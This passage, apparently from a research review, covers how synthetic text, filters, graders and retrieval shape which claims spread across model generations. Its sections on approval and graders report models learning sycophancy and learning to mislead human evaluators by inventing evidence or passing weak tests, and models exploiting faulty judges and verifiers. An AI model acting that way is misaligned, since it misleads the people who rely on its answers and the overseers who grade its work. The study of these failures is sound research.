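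In Le's model and theirs, people return to doing the work themselves once the AI system becomes bad enough. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a case in which people don't return. The AI system gives good advice about each person's situation, while general knowledge depends on the effort people put into learning. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge eventually disappears even though the personal advice remains good.

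## How filters and graders choose what is copied

People who check facts bring true statements into the training text, but developers also decide which statements the next model will learn from. If a filter keeps 60 percent of the false answers to a question and 50 percent of the true ones, the odds of the false answer grow by a factor of 1.2 in every generation, as in the two-variant model, even if it has no other advantage. If the percentages were swapped, the filter would drive the false answer out at the same rate.

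### From reward to copying success

Some filters choose the best of several candidates. Users of image generators do this when they keep one picture out of four, and some of the pictures they keep end up in public training datasets. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) calculates how such choices affect a lineage of models.

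In their model, each text x has a reward r(x), which measures how strongly the grader favours it. A model writes K candidates, and the grader picks each one with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)). A text can fill any of the K places in the batch, so if it has a share p(x) of the model's output, its share of the kept text is

p′(x) = p(x) × E[K exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + S)]

where S is the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 candidates. When K is large, the denominator comes close to K times the average of exp(r) over everything the model writes. The K cancels, leaving

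p′(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

The denominator is now the same for every text, so it cancels when the equation for a false answer is divided by the equation for a true one. Each generation therefore multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(r_F − r_T).

A reward advantage of 0.1 gives a factor of about 1.105. A grader with that preference would pick the false answer over the true one in only 52.5 percent of direct comparisons, but false answers would still rise from 1 percent to a majority in 46 generations. With an advantage of 1, the false answer would win 73 percent of direct comparisons, and the same rise would take five generations. Fewer candidates weaken the effect. With four, an advantage of 0.1 gives a factor of about 1.08, and no text can more than quadruple its share in one round.

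Ferbach and colleagues prove that without fresh data, the loop ends up producing only the texts with the highest reward among those the first model could write. Texts that tie for the highest reward keep their original relative proportions. If a grader gives a true answer and a false one the same reward, selection leaves their relative odds unchanged. Selection therefore favours true answers only to the extent that they earn higher rewards than false ones. The proof assumes unlimited text and a model that fits it perfectly, so it leaves out drift and learning errors.

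Their experiments with an image generator show that a grader can favour something it was never meant to judge. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, and the filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes took over within ten rounds, as expected. Another run rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever object it recognised, without targeting any particular kind. The proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some objects than others. A grader of text that rewards confident wording could likewise favour false answers if they tend to sound more confident than true ones.

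Fresh data limit the takeover. If 10 percent of the fresh statements on a question are false, and the grader picks the synthetic ones from many candidates, the formula gives these long-run shares of false statements in the training text:

| Reward advantage of the false answer | Half of each training set fresh | A tenth of each training set fresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 29% |
| 1 | 34% | 86% |

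These figures assume honest graders with fixed tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect image generators from people who deliberately chose misleading outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows users' preferences to change along with the model and identifies this drift as a further risk. People who often see a false answer could come to prefer it, and its reward would then rise as it spread.

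### Filters that keep what is typical

Le classifies filters by the social learning strategy they resemble. Conformist filters keep text similar to what is already common, payoff filters keep text that scores well, and critical filters test text against real-world evidence.

To test a conformist filter, Le returned to OPT-125m and the closed loop with Wikipedia text. In each generation the model wrote 8,000 blocks of 64 tokens, and the filter kept the 4,000 to which the model gave the highest probability. After ten generations, the training text contained 5% of its original rare words, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The model's writing also became repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per thousand words instead of 940. The random filter gave almost the same results as no filter.

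Using human text as the standard did not help. In the trigram lineages trained on Darwin, Le kept the sentences that best matched word sequences in human writing. After twelve generations, 3 percent of the rare words were left and perplexity on human text had grown 107-fold, compared with 20 percent and 7.7-fold when a random half was kept. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56 percent of them, but perplexity still grew 12-fold because the filter also kept the errors around those words. Filtering by the trigram models' own probabilities did no worse than random selection. Conformist filters therefore vary widely in how much damage they do.

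Le counted words rather than facts, but a conformist filter should also help whichever factual answer is already common. Majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, gives more direct evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes an experiment in which only 37 percent of the majority answers were right at the start. Even so, 92 percent of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so rightly earned nothing.

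That protection lasts only while the wrong answers stay scattered. In a longer experiment, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps, while the rewards kept rising. The model was probably converging on the same wrong answers, which voting then reinforced. Average scores can hide such losses. In another study that Gupta and Joshi report, three models' accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent.

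A model's own probabilities are also a poor guide to which of its answers is right. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was accurate to within 1 percent in 60.4 percent of cases, but the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that accurate in only 19.2 percent.

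Filters can also work against conformity. Le cites work by Drayson and colleagues in which a detector of machine-written text prevented collapse. Such a detector penalises what has become too common by removing text with features that models overuse, but it does not test whether a statement is true.

### Filters that keep what scores well

The best-known payoff filter is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model is trained to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that *t* rounds of picking from many candidates produce the same distribution as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/*t*. Approval therefore affects copying success in the same way whether it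 is applied through filtering or training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this exponential formula to study how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it does not, and let β measure how strongly training pushes towards reward. The change in the rate of agreement is

cov(A, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)]

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with exp(βr) as copying success. If a model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, and agreeing answers always score 0.5 more than corrections, training with β = 1 raises the rate to 41 percent. If the model knows the subject well and almost never agrees, the reward has little variation to act on, so the rate hardly changes. False agreement is again most likely to spread on obscure subjects.

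Agreement can increase even if people rate corrections higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is persuasive enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3. But at selection strength β = 1, their average weight is 2.91, compared with 2.72 for corrections, so training favours agreement. At β = 0.5, it favours corrections. Stronger selection gives more weight to the few best-scoring texts, and a grader that is right on average can still be wrong about those.

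People seem to reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, rewards often favoured agreement, and these gaps in reward caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered.

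Approval can also favour wrong answers that are hard to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to write programs and to answer two-choice questions about long passages, arguing for the answer they chose. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

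| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, votes from a public chatbot comparison site | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests but failed harder ones. Selection made certain errors more common because the graders had missed them, though nobody had rewarded deception as such.

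These models are old and small by current standards, and the time limits made the evaluators' job harder, but the same problem appears when capable language models grade the answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that reasoned before scoring resisted the simpler tricks, but the models trained against them learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. Those models won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

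A filter that relies on a faulty judge can fill a loop with worthless text without spreading false beliefs. One judge so often accepted phrases that sound like the start of an argument that 94 percent of the outputs became just "Thought Process:". Training against a judge that marked answers right or wrong collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers. These outputs are extremely easy to copy but make no claim.

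### Filters that test text against the world

Some filters can test a claim directly. A developer can run a program, compare a mathematics answer with an answer key, or check a proof with software. These checks add information the model did not have. People also add such information when they check a model's answer before repeating it. Few checks are perfect, so their value depends on the errors they make.

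Feng and colleagues analyse a filter that keeps correct synthetic answers with probability φ and incorrect ones with probability ψ. If a share *p* of the model's answers are wrong, correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the kept text when (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, with two possible labels and unlimited data, the next model is always right if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below a breakdown point, and always wrong if it is above, because the model learns the majority pattern in the filtered data. The breakdown point is 50 percent without a filter, 75 percent with a filter that keeps 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and 100 percent with a perfect filter.

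A language model that reproduces the shares of true and false answers in its training text changes more gradually. With the same filter, each round divides the odds of false answers by three, so a false share of 75 percent falls to 50, then 25, then 10. If each model also turns a tenth of the true answers it learned into false ones and never corrects a false one, the false share of the kept text settles at about 6 percent. At this error rate, the filter has to keep true answers about 22 percent more often than false ones for them to remain the majority.

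In the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues trained new models on up to ten million synthetic answers, 50 times as many examples as the original model was trained on. Without a filter, the new models did worse than the original. Filtering the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled the original accuracy, and accuracy rose steadily as the checker improved.

They also had Llama 2 write summaries of news articles. Training on the eighth of these summaries that had the most words in common with human-written ones produced a better model than training on the entire set of human ones. Being good at a task does not make a model good at spotting another model's mistakes. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but when it chose which of Llama 2's summaries to train on, the result was about the same as choosing at random.

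Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, reach a less optimistic conclusion about imperfect checkers. They study a model that estimates numbers and a checker that accepts a value if it is close enough to a reference value. They prove that repeated rounds of generating, checking and retraining pull the model's estimates towards the checker's reference value, wherever they started. A stricter checker speeds this up but does not change the end point.

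Suppose a city has 500,000 people and a checker accepts any estimate within 50,000 of 520,000, a range that includes the true figure. A model whose estimates average 450,000 will improve at first, as the checker removes its lowest guesses. Its average will then rise above the true figure and settle near 520,000. A developer who stopped measuring after a few rounds would see only the improvement. The checker acts as an attractor, much as a learner's prior does in iterated learning.

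Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a handwritten-digit generator initially trained on only 500 real images. After 40 rounds with a strong checker, its images were almost as realistic as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real ones. With weaker checkers, progress stopped early or reversed.

The two theories differ because they assume different kinds of error. In Feng and colleagues' theory, the checker judges each example independently, and the truth stays in the majority below the breakdown point. In Yi and colleagues' theory, the checker's errors are all in the same direction, so more rounds make them worse. A falsehood that a checker consistently favors can spread even if the checker is right about most things.

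### How good a checker has to be

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a rule for reinforcement learning in which a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Let J be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The equations are those of natural selection, with reward in place of copying success. Training runs on Python problems changed direction near J = 0, as predicted.

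By this rule, errors slow learning without changing its outcome, and random errors often do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted the results of program tests used to train models. The models' best score was 0.892 with 5 percent of correct programs rejected and 5 percent of incorrect ones accepted, and 0.869 with both rates at 30 percent.

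Rad and colleagues' rule fails when a model can learn which errors a checker makes. A checker might accept every true answer and 1 percent of false ones. If it picks that 1 percent at random, a false answer is copied, on average, a hundredth as often as a true one, but if it always accepts the same kind of false answer, answers of that kind are copied as often as true ones. In one controlled test that Gupta and Joshi report, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

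A checker that accepts wrong outputs can also do more harm than one that rejects correct ones. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, repeatedly trained a model on its own programs, always keeping the same number. When every kept program was correct, the share of new problems solved rose by 7.4 percentage points. It rose by 3.6 points when half were correct and by 1.9 when a quarter were, so the gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. Throwing away three-quarters of the correct candidates made no measurable difference, as long as enough remained to reach that number.

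Text that passes a given checker contains a larger share of errors when the questions are hard. If a checker keeps 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, 90 percent of the kept answers are correct when the model is right half the time, but only 32 percent are correct when the model is right 5 percent of the time. Synthetic text on a difficult subject therefore needs a much stricter check to be as accurate as text on an easy one.

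A filter can also be too lenient to have any effect. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a model wrote complete video games from short descriptions. A basic check accepted 887 of 888 games, although only 73 of them started without errors, and training on the accepted games did not improve the model. When the filter required an error-free start, three rounds of training raised the share of games that started cleanly from 8.8 to 42.2 percent, on types of game the model had not trained on. The share that both started and matched their description, as assessed by a separate judge, rose from 5 to 14 percent. Most of the games that started still did not match their description, which the filter had never tested.

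### What developers can check

Checking answers automatically is now a standard part of post-training. Gupta and Joshi trace the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the recipe for the open model Tülu 3, and say DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. Most open reasoning models are now trained this way. DeepSeek-R1's developers preferred fixed rules to learned graders partly because rules are harder to exploit. Yi and colleagues cite DeepSeek-Coder as an example of a system whose developers generate outputs, check them and retrain.

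These checks work best in mathematics and programming, and even there they make mistakes. Rules that compare an answer with a key tend to reject correct answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and they had often been rejected because the model used a different language, format or notation. Program tests tend to let wrong code through. For 28.5 percent of the real software-repair tasks in one sample, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Proof-checking software confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

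Rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones have different effects on what spreads. If an answer key lists only "0.5", the answer "1/2" is rejected and never copied, although both are correct. This favors one way of writing the answer but does little to spread falsehood. Weak tests allow wrong programs to be copied as often as correct ones, as long as the tests don't cover the fault.

Outside these subjects, filters often test something other than truth. Yi and colleagues mention grammar checkers and language models acting as judges as common ways to screen synthetic text. A false sentence can be grammatical, and it could also pass a quality filter like the one Guo and colleagues used. The K2 Team produced part of its synthetic corpus by rephrasing. A rephrased passage is easy to compare with the original, but the comparison tests only whether the rephrasing is faithful, so a faithful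 rephrasing of a false passage would pass.

For medicine, science and open-ended writing, developers often rely on language models that score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria a good answer should meet. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, a weak judge wrongly credited 10 percent of medical criteria and 20 percent of scientific ones, measured against a panel of leading models. During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 percent. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, the rubric had left out something that mattered, since other judges who compared the answers without it preferred those of the untrained model on 78 percent of prompts.

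Gupta and Joshi also report a rough threshold from one study, in which judges that were right at most 81 percent of the time made a model worse than when it started, while those that were right at least 92 percent of the time improved it. Adding more judges is of limited help because they share mistakes. By one estimate, nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent ones. A false claim that most models accept as true will therefore tend to pass every judge.

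Some traits can pass through any filter that examines only the visible content. A teacher model's preference for owls spread to student models even after the teacher's data was filtered, and Xie and Hu conclude that removing examples based on their meaning is not enough to stop harmful traits from spreading this way.

Arbitrary facts are the hardest to check with little effort. No calculation can confirm an obscure person's birthday or the name of a football club's current coach, and a judge model trained on the same text as the model it grades is likely to be missing the same fact or to have learned the same outdated answer. A developer can compare such claims with a register or database, but somebody has to keep that record up to date.

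## What survives when models rewrite each other's text

Models may rewrite a claim several times before it reaches a developer's filter. For example, one model summarises a report, someone publishes the summary, and another model finds it through search and uses it to write an article. The claim can survive, change or disappear at each step.

Researchers study this process with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. Psychologists first used them with people, each of whom retold the previous person's version of a story. In the language model version, each model receives the previous model's text in its prompt and rewrites it. Because no model's weights change, a chain shows which statements reach the text that a developer may later collect, but not what a model trained on that text would learn.

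### Retelling and summarising

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) is the earliest such study of a language model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield took the material from five earlier experiments with people and asked ChatGPT to shorten each text, leaving out information if necessary. ChatGPT then summarised its summary, and summarised the result once more. They ran five of these three-step chains for each experiment.

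ChatGPT kept the same kinds of detail that people had kept. Details that fitted gender stereotypes survived about 6 percentage points more often than details that did not, negative events 12 points more often than positive ones, and social information 32 points more often than other information. The largest gap, 52 points, was between warnings of danger and other statements about a product. A warning that a shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles was much more likely to survive than a remark that the fabric might smell.

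Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not measure truth, and most of their material was fiction, but one result bears on accuracy. In one story a man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved such ambiguous details negatively, and a summary that calls the man a thief adds a claim that was not in the original. Most of the changes happened in the first summary, so using the model once can produce them.

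*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024) found no such drift towards the negative. The emotional tone of ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable, according to ratings by 1,068 people. The results may differ because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived, while the raters judged whole retellings, including anything new. ChatGPT may keep the unpleasant details and add others that balance them.

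In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for attractors in longer chains. They started from 20 human texts and told six models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran each combination of text, model and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains of 50 steps. They measured each text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

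To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

The attractor lies at I / (1 − s), and for positive *s* its strength is 1 − s. Suppose a chain leaves each text with 400 characters plus a fifth of its original length, so that I = 400 and s = 0.2. The attractor then lies at 500 characters and has a strength of 0.8. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 800 after one chain and 560 after a second, and further chains would bring it closer to 500.

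Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is easy to meet because any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Continuing a text pulled it towards an attractor more strongly than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing had the weakest pull. Rephrasing, which the K2 Team used to make part of its synthetic corpus, therefore preserves more of the original than the other two tasks.

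The effects also varied by model, with texts growing shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one rewriting but much more toxic after nine, so testing only the first rewriting would have been misleading about which model's text ended up more toxic.

Truth was not among the four properties. Perez and colleagues mention work by Chuang and colleagues, who simulated groups of models exchanging opinions and found a strong bias towards factual information that is not seen in people. This is evidence against the prediction, at least for claims about which the models already have reliable knowledge. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, preliminary simulation in which groups of ten models passed on stories. The stories became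 more alike, and did so fastest when every model could read every other model's work.

### A news article after a hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps from each starting text. At each step, they told the model to share the important parts of the message with the next AI agent. One starting text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, in which they had marked 26 pieces of information.

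On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Only about nine pieces remained after 20 steps, and the text lost little after that. A steady loss would have left about 21 pieces at that point. The chain copied accurately only after it had removed most of the content, like Morin's photocopier, which copies a page perfectly once it has turned it black.

The city's name survived in every chain, the City Council in half of them and the result of its vote in 30 percent. Quotations, percentages and hedges had half-lives of one to three steps. Such losses could make an opinion read as fact. In the original, a councilman who had voted against the plan argued that the budget was likely to increase. Dropping the councilman and the word "likely" from a later version leaves a flat prediction that the budget will increase.

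Ghafouri and Ferrara's next experiment suggests that confidence doesn't always grow. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners with the same factual content, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts' assertiveness initially ran from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten were near 4.4, with tentative texts gaining up to 1.8 points and assertive ones losing up to 2.6. A well-supported claim and a speculative one would end up worded with almost equal confidence, so a reader or a filter could no longer use the wording to tell them apart.

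Competition between arguments had a clearer effect. Some texts contained four arguments about a policy, two of a kind people tend to find persuasive and two of a weaker kind. The chains preserved 25 percent of the key ideas in the persuasive arguments and 14 percent of those in the weak ones. Arguments for and against the policy survived equally well. When a text contained only one argument, the persuasive ones had little or no advantage. This matches the theory's description of selection among competing content, but the selection favours persuasive arguments, and a false argument can be persuasive as easily as a true one.

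Strong emotion helps urban legends spread among people, but it weakened when models rewrote text. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote several versions of a social media post about a new job, and the most excited version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity. A false story that depends on disgust or outrage might therefore lose some of its advantage when models retell it, although Acerbi and Stubbersfield's results suggest that its alarming details would survive.

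Ghafouri and Ferrara also recorded whether details survived, not whether they were true. Their chains mostly deleted information without replacing it, so they would produce more gaps than false statements. People who read the final versions remembered fewer facts but rated the text as more credible and polished than the original. Human graders might therefore approve such text more readily.

### False claims that return as input

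*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tests whether false claims survive rewriting. Liu paired each of twelve facts with a version in which one detail was wrong. In the false versions, for example, the guitarist Carlos Santana was born in 1948 instead of 1947, and a NASA briefing about Mars took place in Houston instead of Washington. Four models wrote about these facts: Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Qwen3.8.

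For each fact and model, two writers each wrote one short article for a general audience per round, for five rounds. Each writer worked from twelve items. Six gave the false version, two gave the true version and two supplied shared context. The other two differed between conditions from the third round on, when one condition used the previous round's articles and the other used outside material of the same length. The writers were not told which version was true.

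A language model then read each article and recorded whether it contained the complete false claim, and whether it endorsed or rejected that claim. The table shows the number of articles out of 96 in the final round:

| The article… | Outside material | Returned articles | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 (2.1 to 13.5) |
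| contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.2 (−4.2 to 11.5) |
| endorses it | 22 | 14 | −8.3 (−22.9 to 6.3) |
| explicitly rejects it | 15 | 18 | +3.1 (−3.1 to 10.4) |
| adopts the true version | 25 | 22 | −3.1 (−9.4 to 3.1) |

When generated articles were fed back to the models as input, more of the new articles contained the false claim, but fewer endorsed it. Only the increase in articles containing the claim is clearly larger than chance would produce, and six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi. A second model that checked the same articles also found an increase, from 79 to 84, but by its count the total for the other three models fell from 65 to 63.

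A claim can persist without endorsement because a writer with conflicting sources can report both versions and take no side. One article about the NASA briefing stated, "Most community posts place the event in Houston", and added that others placed it in Washington. The next writer can repeat the error from this article even though it doesn't assert that the briefing was in Houston. With outside material, six of the eight final articles about this briefing included Houston without rejecting it, and two endorsed it. With returned articles, all eight included it and none endorsed it. The effect varied by claim, and a false quotation attributed to the German politician Heiko Maas became less common when articles returned.

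A cautious sentence that mentions a false claim still adds a copy of that claim to a training corpus, whether or not anyone believes it. A model may also learn the claim from that sentence, since Mayne and colleagues found that a model can learn a claim from documents that label it false. A later summary might even remove the caution, because hedges disappeared much sooner than place names in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. Liu trained no models, so these further effects are plausible but untested.

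The outside material limits what the experiment can show, because false versions outnumbered true ones by three to one in both the eight permanent items and the replacements. An article that said most posts placed the briefing in Houston was therefore describing its sources correctly. Nine in ten articles contained the false claim because of the material Liu supplied, so only the difference between the conditions is evidence about recirculation.

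Even that difference may have arisen because writers who received returned articles saw the false claim slightly more often. Three-quarters of the replacement items contained it, whereas almost all of the returned articles probably did, if earlier rounds resembled the last. Liu did not test the reverse case, in which true items outnumber false ones, so we can't tell whether recirculation helps false claims in particular or whichever version is more common.

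Another of Liu's experiments suggests that outside sources mattered more than the articles fed back to the writers. Liu edited second-round articles to remove the false detail, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location", and gave them to new writers. This made almost no difference. Across the twelve facts, 35 of 48 articles included the false claim without rejecting it when the detail stayed in, and 36 of 48 did when Liu had removed it. A repetition gave 36 in both cases. The other items still named Houston, and the writers took the city from them.

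### Which text a search returns

Liu decided what each writer would read, but on the web a search system usually decides. Many chatbots search before they answer and add the passages they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A passage that search systems rank highly reaches more writers, which increases its copying success before anyone has judged its content.

Several studies have found that search systems tend to rank text written by models above text written by people. The studies mostly concern dense retrievers, which convert a question and each passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that these systems overrate passages with low perplexity, the predictable kind of text that language models tend to write.

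Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, trace the preference to how developers train the retrievers. They used two collections in which every human passage has a counterpart that Llama 2 rewrote with the same meaning. They tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with labelled answers. The table shows how often a relevant passage of each kind came first:

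| Retriever | Scientific claims: human / model-written | General questions: human / model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, before | 27.7% / 22.7% | 23.5% / 19.6% |
| Contriever, after | 24.0% / 31.0% | 25.9% / 32.5% |
| E5, before | 5.3% / 20.3% | 33.2% / 19.7% |
| E5, after | 9.3% / 13.7% | 11.2% / 13.3% |

Before this training, Contriever preferred human passages, and E5's preference depended on the collection. Afterwards, both preferred model-written versions on both collections. For Contriever, the model-written passage was 25 to 30 percent more likely than the human one to come first. That would be a large advantage in the two-variant model if it held in every generation.

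Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation and found that perplexity, as measured by the retrievers themselves, agreed with relevance only about as often as chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes another explanation that also involves training, which is that retrievers learn from relevance labels to treat certain surface features as signs of relevance, and model-written text happens to have those features. The preference could also reinforce itself, because retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained on model-written passages came to favour such passages strongly.

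However, both versions of each passage have the same meaning, so the preference does not directly favor false statements. It would favor them only if models were wrong more often than people on the question, or if many models repeated the same mistake.

The same caution applies to models that choose between texts. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which product they would recommend. The study also tested abstracts of scientific papers and plot summaries of films. When GPT-4 wrote one of the texts, the models chose the item it described 89 percent of the time for products, 78 percent for papers and 70 percent for films, compared with 36, 61 and 58 percent for people. The gap suggests that models respond to something other than quality, but only 13 people took part, and there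 was no gap for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the text.

Ranking by language models can also filter out harmful text. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added deliberately harmful pages to a collection. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, exposed about 19 percent of the harmful content, and rankers based on language models suppressed more of it. So a search system that favours the style of language models may still reduce the spread of some false claims.

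In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps finding its own writing. In one version of their simulation, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. A model then expanded one of the answers into an article, which replaced one of the pages, and the process was repeated. Of 1,528 simulations with 1,019 questions, 79.6 percent ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. A control without self-written articles did not collapse.

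For one question, Druck and Smith asked models to name the best streamers on the video site Twitch. The ten answers differed at first, and the streamer xQc appeared in half of them. After five rounds, xQc appeared in all ten, and Ninja, a streamer who had often appeared at first, was in none. Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, and a different set of names survived each time. That resembles drift, but it happened much faster than drift alone would, because the models cited their own articles more often than other pages, even those of similar quality. One of these articles was sometimes enough to start the collapse.

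Druck and Smith left out factual questions because they reasoned that a model's responses should already agree when a question has one correct answer. Their result therefore concerns variety, not truth. They also added no new human writing during the simulations. If a false answer to a factual question appeared in the first few generated articles, the same process might entrench it, but it could just as easily entrench a true one.

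### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is one documented error that appears in scanned documents, language models and published papers, though it did not necessarily pass through them in that order. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages had two columns, and digitisation joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other.

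The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently for an unrelated reason. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently completed them with the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced it. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers use for training.

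People were slow to remove the phrase even after someone noticed it. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025) reports that a Russian chemist spotted it in 2022, in a paper that Springer Nature retracted two years later. When the phrase appeared in a 2024 Elsevier paper about cellulose made by bacteria, the journal's editor defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

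The case shows that a meaningless error with no obvious appeal can last through several generations of models. It is much weaker evidence that models put the phrase into the papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suggested that a model had picked up the phrase and that a network of fraudulent authors had then plagiarised the model's text. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* (2025) describes his theory as seemingly proven, but the completion test shows only that the phrase was in the models' training data. The papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3, and later authors could have repeated the translation error or copied from those papers.

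The case also does not show one model learning the phrase from another, because GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could each have learned it from the same web pages. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that he expects such errors to cause more problems as training data includes more model-written text. The phrase has also not come close to replacing the correct term. The snippets in the test came from the papers where the error began, so they were far more likely to elicit the nonsense phrase than an ordinary question about microscopes would be.

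Attempts to expose the error have produced more copies of it, in news articles and reports on the investigations. A keyword filter could remove the phrase from future training text, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

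## Where the comparison with human culture fails

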